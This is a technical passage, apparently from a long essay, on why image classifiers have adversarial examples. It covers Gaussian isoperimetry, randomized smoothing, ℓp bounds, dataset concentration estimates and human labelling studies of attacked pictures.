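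α₁z₁² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1,

where the zᵢ are the rotated coordinates and the αᵢ depend on what the network has learned. It makes no errors on either sphere exactly when every αᵢ is between 0.59 (that is, 1/1.3²) and 1.

With unlimited data, training found such a solution, and the network had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million random points from each sphere, yet most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range. (The paper gives 325 in one place and 394 in another, with estimated error rates of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹.) A random point on the inner sphere spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the sum is close to the average of the αᵢ, and coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker moves the point towards a few coordinates whose coefficients are too high, so the low ones no longer offset them.

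They also started one network from a perfect solution and continued training it. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again. Training lowered the loss by making the network more confident on typical points, even though this made it wrong on very rare ones. So in this task the error rate is above zero because of limited data and the training objective, not isoperimetry.

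Dimension also matters, but the theorem captures only part of its effect. The attack found no errors on ReLU networks trained with fewer than 100 dimensions. The average distance settled at about 0.7 with 100 dimensions and 0.18 with 500. At a fixed error rate, the theorem's bound would shrink by a factor of only √5 (about 2.2) from 100 to 500 dimensions. The measured distance shrank by a factor of nearly four, so the networks must also have become less accurate or moved further from the optimum.

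Gilmer and colleagues were rightly cautious about real pictures, because handwritten digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. To serve as a set of errors, they built a half-space along the direction in which MNIST digits vary most. It contained 1% of the digits, and the average digit was 6.59 away from it. Another half-space, along a direction of little variation, contained only 0.01% of the digits, yet the average distance to it was just 0.084. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had an average distance of 1.3 to its nearest error, so its error rate on clean digits does not force its adversarial errors to be nearly as close as they are. The noise account avoids this problem by counting errors on noisy copies of a picture, whose distribution is known exactly, but it must then relate those errors to the original picture.

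### A guarantee that runs the other way

So far the argument has gone from frequent errors in noise to nearby adversarial errors. Randomized smoothing goes from rare errors in noise to a region with no adversarial errors in it. A smoothed classifier runs an ordinary network, the base network, on many noisy copies of a picture and returns the label that comes up most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far someone can move the picture without changing the result of this vote. If the winning label has a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up has p_B, no change with an ℓ2 length below

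R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winner. With only two classes this becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the winning label is correct, the noise error rate is μ = 1 − p_A, and R equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ). That is the same expression as the half-space distance, so an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 again gives 0.23.

The proof asks what the worst possible base network would be. Fix a change δ to the picture. We know only that the network gives the right label to a share p_A of the noisy copies around the original picture, and we want to know how small that share could become around the changed one. To do the most damage, the errors should be at points that the shift makes much more likely. How much more likely a point becomes depends only on how far along δ it lies, so the worst error set is everything beyond a plane at right angles to δ. With this half-space, the share of correct copies after the change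 is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. The share stays above one half, and the vote stays correct, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Half-spaces are thus the extreme case in both theorems. Among error sets with the same probability, a half-space is best at keeping noisy images away from errors but makes the vote least stable. When the base network is linear with two classes, the vote always agrees with it and both limits are exact.

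For any other network, the guarantee covers only the vote over noisy copies, not the network itself. In the small-ball example, the network misclassifies a point 0.05 from the clean image, but the vote there is right because noisy copies of that point almost never land in the ball.

The other invented error set gives the opposite result. The network correctly classifies every image within 5.71 of the clean image. Moving the clean image by 1.36 puts half of its noisy copies more than 5.71 from the original, and if it moves any farther, the vote is wrong. The vote's guarantee of 0.23 still holds, but the network is more robust without the vote. Robustness to noise is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the base network to be robust, though it is sufficient for the vote to be.

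Cohen and colleagues drew the same distinction when they compared their work with the noise paper. Earlier researchers had hypothesized a relation between two properties of the same network, whereas smoothing uses a network's performance in noise to build a different classifier. The smoothing theorem therefore needs no assumption about flatness.

The method works on large photographs. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy pictures to build an ImageNet classifier that labelled 67% of clean test pictures correctly. For 49% of the pictures, they could also guarantee the correct answer against any change of length up to 0.5. Guaranteeing a length of 3.0 required much stronger noise, which reduced clean accuracy to 44% and the guaranteed share to 12%. The number of noisy copies also limits the guarantee, because they used 100,000 copies of each picture to estimate how often the classifier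 gives each label. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest radius they can guarantee with 99.9% confidence is about 4σ.

Real votes are also more stable than the half-space case. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reports that attacks on an ImageNet classifier succeeded on 17% of pictures when the changes could be as large as 1.5 times the guaranteed radius, and on 53% at twice the radius. If the base network's boundary had been flat, a successful change would always have existed just beyond the radius. Some of the difference may come from the attack, which could have missed errors, and some from the sampling, which makes the guaranteed radius slightly too small.

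### What an explanation would have to do

According to one old view in the philosophy of science, explaining something means showing that it was to be expected. A defender of the noise account can say that the account meets this standard, because anyone who knows the error rates in noise should expect errors at about the distances where attacks succeed.

A critic will reply that the network's errors in noise need explaining as much as its adversarial errors do, since people can read pictures through noise that makes a network fail. Predicting one quantity from another also doesn't necessarily explain it. We can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Fawzi and colleagues used the relation between noise and adversarial distance in the opposite direction to Gilmer and his co-authors. They started from a short distance to the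 boundary and derived how much random noise a network can withstand, a result they called a "blessing of dimensionality". An equation that can be used in both directions doesn't show which quantity depends on the other. Perhaps neither does, and both depend on where training has put the boundary.

The defender's best reply is that the relation runs in only one direction once we drop the assumption of flatness. A 1% error rate on noisy images guarantees nearby errors in any network, but the presence of nearby errors doesn't determine the error rate, as the small ball shows. Leaving a further question open is not a weakness either, because every explanation leaves something unexplained. Replacing two puzzles with one is progress, especially when we can estimate the remaining quantity by counting mistakes. The sphere task is an encouraging precedent, since Gilmer and colleagues could trace the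 errors to the training data and the loss once the problem had become one of ordinary errors.

That reply is strong for noisy images, but a one-way implication still doesn't establish a cause. Smoke implies a fire but doesn't cause it. The critic can also point out that the implication is no longer one-way for clean images, where the argument has to assume that the boundary is nearly flat. If the boundary is flat, how often noise crosses it determines how far away it is, so the error rate under noise and the adversarial distance describe the same fact.

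A more useful test is whether errors could move farther away without a matching drop in the error rate in noise. If a network is already close to the theorem's limit, errors can move much farther from noisy images only if the network makes fewer of them in noise, so the error rate explains that distance fairly fully. It explains less for clean images, since adversarial training on CIFAR-10 moved errors farther from them than the error rates in noise would predict.

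## Pixel-wise limits and other changes outside the Gaussian bound

The half-space formula, the isoperimetric theorem and the smoothing guarantee all use ℓ2 distance. Most research on defences limits the ℓ∞ distance instead, usually to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so an attacker can change every pixel value by up to eight steps of an 8-bit image. If the boundary is flat, the error rate in noise determines the ℓ2 distance from the image to the boundary exactly, but on CIFAR-10 the ℓ∞ distance could still vary by a factor of up to 55.

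### Why the direction of the boundary matters

A flat boundary has a weight for each pixel value, w₁, …, wₙ, which we can scale so that their squares add up to 1. The label changes when the weighted sum of the pixel values has shifted by a certain amount, the margin d. With this scaling, d is also the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. As Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear models implies, changes of up to ε per value can shift the sum by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is

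d∞ = d / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

The denominator is 1 if a single pixel value has all the weight, and √n if all n values have equal weight. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so the noise error rate depends only on d and σ and gives no information about the denominator.

For a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, d is 0.23. The table shows what this means for boundaries that depend equally on different numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values:

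| Values the boundary depends on | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance | Steps of an 8-bit image | Noisy copies with an error within 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 59 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.074 | 19 | 9% |
| 55 | 0.23 | 0.031 | 8 | 50% |
| 300 | 0.23 | 0.013 | 3.4 | 99.9% |
| 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.0042 | 1.1 | practically all |

An attacker limited to changes of 8/255 can't reach the boundary in the top row, but needs about an eighth of that to reach the boundary in the bottom row.

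Most directions are close to the bottom row. If we draw the weights at random from a bell curve, their absolute values add up to about 44, which puts the boundary at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.0053. For a boundary with that direction to lie beyond 8/255, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would have to fall to about 10⁻⁴³. The noise account therefore predicts that networks are vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks if their boundaries depend on many pixel values.

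Ordinary networks behave as if this were true. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78% of clean pictures correctly and 0.0% under attack at 8/255. But the extra premise is about what a network has learned, which can't be inferred from its error rate in noise. It needs evidence such as Goh's finding that a fragile feature can be a faint pattern spread across the whole picture.

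A network could also become more robust in ℓ∞ by relying on fewer pixels, without making fewer errors in noise. The adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust but made more errors in noise, though its boundary is too far from flat for this formula to explain why.

### The inequality for other distances

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to a whole family of distances. The ℓp length of a change δ is (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). It equals the ℓ2 length when p = 2 and approaches the ℓ∞ length as p grows. Suppose that a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ gives the error set a probability μ. For any p ≥ 2, including ℓ∞, the share of points with an error within an ℓp distance of ε is at least

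Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ).

Here ‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ is the largest factor by which the matrix Σ^(1/2) can stretch a vector, measured in ℓp. For ordinary Gaussian noise around an image, this factor is σ.

For ordinary noise, the proof starts from the fact that a change is never longer in ℓp than in ℓ2 when p is at least 2. Every point with an error within ε in ℓ2 therefore also has one within ε in ℓp, so the minimum share of such points that the original inequality gives for ℓ2 also holds for ℓp. For other Gaussian distributions, Prescott and his co-authors rescale the space until the noise is the same in every direction, which introduces the stretching factor. The argument fails for p below 2 because a change can then be longer in ℓp than in ℓ2.

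With ordinary noise and p above 2, the bound is tight for a half-space whose boundary depends on a single pixel value, as in the top row of the table. Prescott and colleagues prove that when noise varies more in some directions than others, the bound is tight in ℓ2 for a half-space facing the direction of greatest variation. In general, they could not establish whether any error set attains the bound, because even approximating the stretching factor is computationally hard.

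The extension is correct but weak for pixel-wise attacks. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, it guarantees only that 2.2% of noisy copies have an error within 8/255, including the 1% that are already errors. To guarantee this for half of the copies, the error rate must be about 38%. Pixel-wise attacks fool real networks far more easily than that, and the theorem can't explain why, because it must also hold for boundaries that depend on one pixel value.

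### Smoothing against pixel-wise attacks

Randomized smoothing has a similar weakness. Its guarantee covers changes up to an ℓ2 length R, but changing all n values by ε produces a length of ε√n, so the guarantee covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√n. With Gaussian noise, this bound cannot be improved using only the share of noisy copies that the base network gets right, because in the worst case the base network's boundary depends equally on every value.

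For CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255 requires an R of 1.74. Even if the base network labelled 99% of noisy copies correctly, σ would have to be about 0.75, on a scale where black to white spans 1. For ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, R would have to be 6.1. With the 100,000 noisy copies per picture that Cohen and colleagues used, the guaranteed radius is at most about 4σ, so reaching 6.1 would take σ of at least 1.5 and a network that still recognised every copy. Their classifier that guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 3.0 on 12% of pictures covers ℓ∞ changes of just under 2/255 on those pictures.

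Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. In 2020, three groups proved limits for every ℓp norm with p above 2. Aounon Kumar and colleagues showed that, for a large class of distributions that add independent noise to each of the n input values, the largest radius smoothing can guarantee shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/2 − 1/p), which for ℓ∞ is 1/√n. Avrim Blum and colleagues showed that any noise that guarantees a given ℓ∞ radius for all base classifiers must have a variance that grows in proportion to n in 99% of the pixel values. Greg Yang and colleagues proved a similar limit for any method that uses only how often the base network gives each label.

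These results limit what anyone can prove from a network's performance in noise. They don't show that robustness in ℓ∞ is impossible, since a method that uses more information about the network could still succeed.

### Are photographs themselves concentrated?

In some high-dimensional distributions, any set with non-negligible probability is close to almost every point, a property called concentration of measure. Gaussian noise has this property in ℓ2, and so do points on a high-dimensional sphere. If photographs had it too, any classifier that mislabelled a few per cent of them would be easy to attack on nearly all the rest, and no defence could help unless it also removed the ordinary mistakes.

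In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) set out to test this on real datasets. They asked how small the share of pictures within a distance ε of an error set could be, if the error set itself contains at least a share α of the pictures. One minus this minimum is the intrinsic robustness, the best robustness that any classifier with an error rate of at least α could have. It depends on the pictures, the distance and α, but not on any particular network.

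Nobody can search all error sets, and searching too freely would give misleading results, because an elaborate error set could stay away from the pictures in a finite sample but lie close to new ones. Mahloujifar and colleagues saw this happen with sets defined by neural networks, so they kept to simple shapes. For ℓ∞, they grouped the most densely packed pictures into clusters, put a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They proved that the best set of this form approaches the true minimum as the numbers of boxes and pictures grow together, but their search might not find the best set.

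Prescott and his co-authors replaced the boxes with half-spaces, for which the distance formula gives the exact distance from every picture. A good half-space faces a direction in which pictures vary a lot, so few of them are just outside it. Its weights should have a small absolute sum, so that an ℓ∞ attacker gains little from changing many values at once. They searched for the best compromise between the two by starting from the main directions in which the pictures vary and tilting each one towards a single pixel value.

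Both methods were tested on artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, where theory gives the exact answer. If errors make up 5% of the data and ε = 1, at least 26.0% of the points must be within ε of an error. The half-space method estimated this minimum at 26.4% and the box method at 89.8%, so the box method greatly overestimated the data's concentration.

On CIFAR-10, both groups assumed an error rate of at least 5%, roughly that of good classifiers at the time. The sets they found contained between 5.1% and 6.1% of the test pictures. The table gives the share of test pictures that were in or near these sets:

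| ℓ∞ limit | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| 4/255 | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

At 8/255, the estimate of intrinsic robustness therefore rose from about 82% to above 93%, close to the maximum of 95% for a 5% error rate. Apart from sampling error, the true value can only be higher, because a better search might find a set with even fewer pictures nearby.

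The new estimates also overturn the earlier conclusion that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was close to the limit set by the data. With each pixel's change limited to 0.3, Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated that any classifier as accurate as this network must be open to attack on about 8.3% of digits. Attacks on the network succeeded on 10.7%, which they judged to be close to that minimum. Prescott and colleagues then found an error set containing 1.25% of the digits, with only 1.75% in or near it.

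Photographs are not concentrated in ℓ2 either. Mahloujifar and colleagues built error sets from balls centred on training pictures, again with α = 5% for CIFAR-10. One set contained 5.14% of the test pictures, and 5.83% were within an ℓ2 distance of 0.49 of it. For another set, 6.56% were within 0.98. Half-spaces chosen by the method from *Adversarial Spheres* gave similar figures of 5.93% and 6.47%. For MNIST, with α = 1%, 2.19% of digits were within 1.58 of the best set, compared with 3.92% for the half-space.

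### How far real classifiers are from the limit

The best recorded robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is still well below 93%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained a large network on 300 million synthetic pictures. The network labels 93.68% of clean pictures correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. RobustBench ranked it first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first.

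Two higher figures have been reported, but other attacks give lower ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the networks on RobustBench, names a modified version of the same network, called MeanSparse, as the most robust, at 75.28%. The leaderboard also gives that figure, but reports that a stronger attack lowers it to 73.10%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% for a network that starts from random internal states, using a version of AutoAttack meant for randomized networks. But in the same paper, the same kind of network was only 70.59% accurate on adversarial examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower its accuracy further.

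Attacks raise the record-holding network's error rate by 20 percentage points, from 6.3% to 26.3%, while the half-space that Prescott and colleagues found grows by only about one point. Even if a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer match their original labels, as Bartoldson and colleagues estimate, about half of the increase remains unexplained. The gap is also large in ℓ2. Bunzel calculates that the 20 defended networks on RobustBench average 76.4% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, whereas the error set above implies that about 94% is possible at nearly the same limit.

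This is strong evidence that the concentration of photographs doesn't cause the vulnerability of existing networks. The obstacle seems to be learning a robust classifier, and this evidence doesn't show that anyone can train one near the limit. To turn the half-space into a classifier, we would have to label every picture outside it correctly and every picture inside it incorrectly, so we would already need to know all the correct labels. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that current training methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to reach human performance on attacked pictures, roughly a billion times what they used for their best network.

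This does not refute Gilmer and colleagues' theorem, which is about noisy copies of one picture. Those copies are concentrated in ℓ2, so if 5.14% of them at σ = 0.1 are errors, at least 99.9% must have an error within an ℓ2 distance of 0.49. For real photographs, at the same distance and error rate, that share can be as low as 5.83%, so a few mistakes on photographs need not put errors close to most other photographs.

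Gilmer and colleagues had acknowledged that classifiers might still be far from any limit that concentration places on clean pictures. The measurements rule out strengthening their case by arguing that ordinary test errors make adversarial examples inevitable.

### Rotations, warps, patches and single pixels

Instead of adding a small number to each pixel value, an attacker can, for example, rotate a photograph by a few degrees, which changes many values by a lot but still looks natural. The isoperimetric theorem can still apply to such changes if a list of Gaussian random numbers describes them. It then limits how much those numbers, rather than the pixel values, have to change to cause an error.

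For rotations, a matching random distribution is easy to make by drawing the angle from a bell curve. Gilmer and colleagues cite work showing that networks lack robustness to random shifts of a picture, which are just as easy to generate. The inequality also holds in one dimension, but the result there is unsurprising. Suppose that the angle has a standard deviation of 10° and that errors begin beyond some angle in one direction. If 1% of random rotations cause an error, the errors begin at 23°, which is larger than most of the random rotations. A rotation combined with horizontal and vertical shifts still takes only three numbers to describe, so an attacker can try a grid of combinations. Any weakness this reveals doesn't depend on high-dimensional geometry.

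Spatial warps involve far more numbers, 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 picture, because they move each pixel slightly sideways and up or down. If these numbers are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s, and 1% of the warps cause errors, then at least half of the random warps are within 2.33s of one that causes an error, although a typical warp has length 45s. The same happens with pixel noise. However, independent movements scramble a picture instead of bending it. In a smooth warp, neighbouring pixels move together, so a few broad patterns account for most of the movement.

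Prescott and colleagues' version of the inequality also covers smooth Gaussian warps, because it allows some directions to vary more than others. But if a warp consisted of just ten patterns with equal variation, its typical length would be only 3.2 times the standard deviation of each pattern, so the bound of 2.33 standard deviations would be not much shorter than the warp itself. Gilmer and colleagues included random elastic distortions in their tests on corrupted pictures, but they measured accuracy and did not look for the nearest harmful warp.

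A patch attack replaces a small area of the picture, as a sticker would, and the attacker can usually put anything in it. We can fill the same area with random noise and count the errors. An 8 by 8 patch in a fixed position takes 192 random numbers, and if the noise is Gaussian, the theorem limits how far a typical random patch is from a harmful one. This distance hardly matters to the attacker, who doesn't have to stay close to any particular patch. It matters more whether any harmful patch exists. A single error among the random patches proves that one does, but finding no errors proves very little, because a harmful patch may be a detailed pattern that random noise would practically never produce.

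Attacks that change only a few pixels have a natural random counterpart in impulse noise, which replaces randomly chosen pixel values with extreme ones. The Gaussian theorem doesn't cover them, since it measures the size of a change and not the number of pixels changed. An inequality for independent random variables, due to Colin McDiarmid, does apply. If the noise affects each of N pixels independently and a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, the number of pixels that an attacker must change in a noisy copy to reach one of those errors is on average at most

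√(N ln(1/μ)/2).

For CIFAR-10, N is 1,024, so a 1% error rate in noise guarantees an average of at most 49 pixels. Actual attacks change far fewer. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests attacks that change 5 or 10 pixels on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 20 on more robust ones. The inequality would guarantee an average of at most 20 pixels only if the error rate in noise were about 46%, so it leaves most of this vulnerability unexplained.

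The half-space model makes the much bolder prediction that changing a few pixels is enough to cause an error. If the boundary with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 depends on a single pixel value, an attacker has to change only one pixel. If it depends equally on all 3,072 values, changing 13 of them from one end of the scale to the other is enough, and five pixels contain 15 values. The boundary that was hardest to reach in ℓ∞ is therefore the easiest to reach when the limit is on the number of pixels. The prediction fits the small numbers of pixels that attackers use, but it assumes that the boundary stays flat for changes with an ℓ2 length of about 3.6, many times the distance to the nearest error.

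Checking the prediction would be hard because an attacker has to choose both which pixels to change and their new values. In the CIFAR-10 tests from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the new attack succeeded in 455 cases where an established group of attacks failed, but failed in 263 cases where the group succeeded. The true number of pixels needed is therefore often lower than the number a single attack finds.

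Text has no natural equivalent of Gaussian noise, because you can't change a word by a small random amount. To explain attacks on text as errors under noise, you would have to start from some other random change, such as typing errors.

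## Whose labels decide what counts as an error

The noise account measures the distance to the nearest error, meaning the nearest image that the classifier labels incorrectly. The dataset gives the correct label for an unaltered photograph, but nobody has labelled the versions changed by an attacker or random noise, so researchers have to choose what the classifier's answer should match.

### Three definitions of an adversarial error

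Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, grouped existing definitions of an adversarial example by which label they compare with the classifier's label for the changed picture. Here, h(x) is the classifier's label for a picture x, c(x) is the picture's true label, and x′ is the changed picture.

| Definition | x′ is an adversarial error if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x): the classifier changes its answer |
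| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the answer is wrong for the changed picture |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x): the answer differs from the original picture's true label |

All three definitions agree if the classifier labels the original correctly and the change doesn't alter the true label. Otherwise they can differ a lot. Diochnos and his co-authors studied rules for strings of 0s and 1s that answer "yes" only if certain positions all contain a 1. Suppose the true rule depends on 2 positions and a classifier has learned a rule that depends on 50. An attacker has to change about 25 positions in a random string to make the classifier answer "yes", so the classifier looks very robust by the prediction-change definition. But it looks very fragile by the error-region definition, because changing one position on average is enough to make "yes" the true answer while the classifier still says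 "no".

The task with two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, shows the opposite disagreement. A classifier that assigns every point to the nearer sphere is perfect on this task. If a point on the inner sphere is moved straight outwards by 0.3, it lands on the outer sphere, and the classifier correctly labels it "outer". The classifier therefore has no adversarial errors at any distance under the error-region definition, but it fails on every point under the corrupted-instance definition once changes of 0.3 are allowed, because a moved point's new label can differ from its original one.

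Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason, and the concentration theorems use it too. They prove that if a classifier mislabels 1% of random strings of n bits, an attacker needs to change at most about 1.17√n bits on average to reach an error, or 117 bits when n is 10,000. Like the theorem about the spheres, this result does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

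Tests of defences usually use the corrupted-instance definition, since the original label is the only one available. Gilmer and colleagues use the error-region definition but assume that noise never changes the correct label, which makes the two definitions agree.

### Failing under attack without any ordinary errors

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) proves that some tasks have adversarial examples for every classifier, even one with no ordinary test errors. Dohmatob credits the first result of this kind to a 2019 paper by Bhagoji and others.

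The argument covers two equally common classes. Each pair contains one input from each class, and the two are within the attacker's limit of each other. If a share q of the inputs can be split into such pairs, with no input used twice, every classifier has an error rate of at least q/2 under attack, because the attacker can turn one member of a pair into the other, and whichever label the classifier gives that input is wrong for one of the two.

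On the spheres, every inner point pairs with the outer point 0.3 directly beyond it, so q is 1 and no classifier can do better than guessing. Changes of 0.15 are enough to cause this, because the attacker can move both points to their midpoint.

This result depends on the corrupted-instance definition. Dohmatob counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the original input's label, even when the attacker has turned that input into a perfect example of the other class. Under the error-region definition, the perfect classifier on the spheres would still make no mistakes. Dohmatob's more general bound, which applies when nearly all of each class lies within some radius of its own centre, depends on the same definition. An attacker who can move an input by the distance between the centres plus twice that radius reduces every classifier to near guessing, but could also replace almost any input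 with almost any input from the other class.

Such results show that adversarial examples need not come from ordinary test errors. They do not contradict the noise account, which starts from errors on noisy inputs, because a classifier with a perfect test score can still make those errors. They also do not explain the attacks that made adversarial examples famous, in which the altered picture looks the same to a person as the original.

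### Does noise leave the label alone?

The spheres also show how the assumption about noise could fail. In 500 dimensions, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.04 moves nearly every copy of a point on the inner sphere to about 1.34 from the centre, just outside the outer sphere. The perfect classifier labels these copies "outer", so its error rate under noise is almost 100% if the copies keep their original label and zero if they take the label of the nearer sphere.

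The isoperimetric theorem applies to any set of points, but the points it describes are errors only if the labels are right. Strong noise is more likely to make a photograph of a dog unidentifiable than to make it look like a cat. A person would then answer "can't tell", but an ordinary classifier has to choose a class, and the convention counts that choice as correct if it happens to match the original label.

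For moderate noise, the assumption looks safe. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) estimates that people's judgements of what a picture shows are stable under random changes up to an ℓ2 length of about 30. The pictures had 150,528 values, so that length corresponds to noise with σ of about 0.08, the level Gilmer and his co-authors used for their slice through the panda photograph.

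We have less direct evidence for stronger noise. The accuracy of a network trained on noisy pictures gives a lower limit on how many labels survive the noise. Gilmer and his co-authors trained and tested networks at several noise levels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.4% at σ = 0.075 and 62.2% at σ = 0.25. On ImageNet, it was 59.7% at σ = 0.6. A network could not pick the right label out of 1,000 for most pictures if the noise had destroyed the evidence. But we can't tell from these figures whether the remaining pictures are unrecognisable or the network is just worse than a person.

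A network that has not trained on noise is a poor substitute for a person when labelling noisy pictures. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) used such a network to estimate how recognisable CIFAR-10 pictures are after adding Gaussian noise of length 16, or σ of about 0.29. It labelled about 15% correctly, compared with 62.2% for Gilmer's noise-trained network at a slightly lower noise level. Much of the drop in accuracy must come from the network's own weakness in noise, which is the failing that the noise account starts from.

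So at σ = 0.1, the level used in most of the CIFAR-10 calculations, changed labels are unlikely to account for many of the mistakes. Assuming that noise leaves the correct label unchanged becomes risky for strong noise, and for any argument that depends on extremely low error rates.

### Small changes that alter what people see

A chosen change to an image can alter its correct label even if random noise of the same length does not. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of that length is imperceptible. A classifier whose output stayed the same under every change up to that length would still label the pineapple a goldfinch.

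They tested this kind of failure on MNIST digits. For each digit, an automated method found a similar training digit from another class, shifted or rotated it slightly to improve the match, and made the original look more like it without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

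| Method | Pixel limit | Digits whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues ran the automated 0.4 images through a network with a mathematical guarantee that no change within this limit could reduce its test accuracy below 87%. The network gave 96% of them the original image's label but matched people's labels for 63%. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels for 12%. The guarantee holds under the corrupted-instance definition, but under the error-region definition the answers that differ from people's labels are mistakes.

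Defences made this worse. Among the automatically generated images at 0.4 that people had relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label for 51% and an adversarially trained one for 16%. MNIST networks can learn to be too robust partly because the dataset is tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts whether a digit is an 8 and hardly changes when the image is altered slightly, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

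A limit of 0.3 or 0.4 is very large, and MNIST is an easy dataset, so the results for photographs matter more. Gaziv and colleagues showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine kinds of animal. With changes of length 30 guided by an adversarially trained network, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

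People show some of the same asymmetry as networks, since they tolerate random changes of length 30 but not the most damaging changes of that length. The asymmetry seems much smaller in people. The half-space formula predicts that a network with a 1% error rate in noise of length 39 on ImageNet has an error at distance 0.23, and nobody has found an error that close for human vision. But these experiments give only an upper limit on how far a picture must change to fool a person, because researchers can't follow a gradient through a person's brain.

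Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether CIFAR-10 pictures keep their original label when attacked within the standard limit of 8/255. Such attacks had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled the attacked versions. A picture counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The others showed no clear object.

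Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%. Bartoldson and his co-authors estimate that people would score 90.5% on the full set of attacked pictures, assuming they correctly label every picture that the network does. The study is small, and the raters mislabelled more than a tenth of the original versions of the same 2,629 pictures, so the attack did not cause all of the shortfall from 100%.

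A less formal test gave a similar result. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within 8/255 on a network that combines several resolutions. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the attacker's target. The only way to check attacks with no size limit is to ask people. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a standard procedure for doing this and reports that none of the earlier human experiments gave statistically significant results.

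The choice of labels matters most for robust networks, because attacks have to make larger and more meaningful changes to fool them, and some of those changes alter what the picture shows. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network fails at ℓ2 distances of around 0.1 or 0.2, where no one sees a difference, so bad labels do not explain the puzzle that the noise account was meant to solve.

Robustness to small changes also doesn't give a network human-like judgement in general. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be half, because exactly one network in each pair matched each choice. But no network did clearly better than the others,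 whereas the majority view of other people predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Another 17 robust networks, which weren't used to make the pictures, matched people on 67.3% of choices, while two people matched each other on 81.3%.

### Counting only plausible error sets

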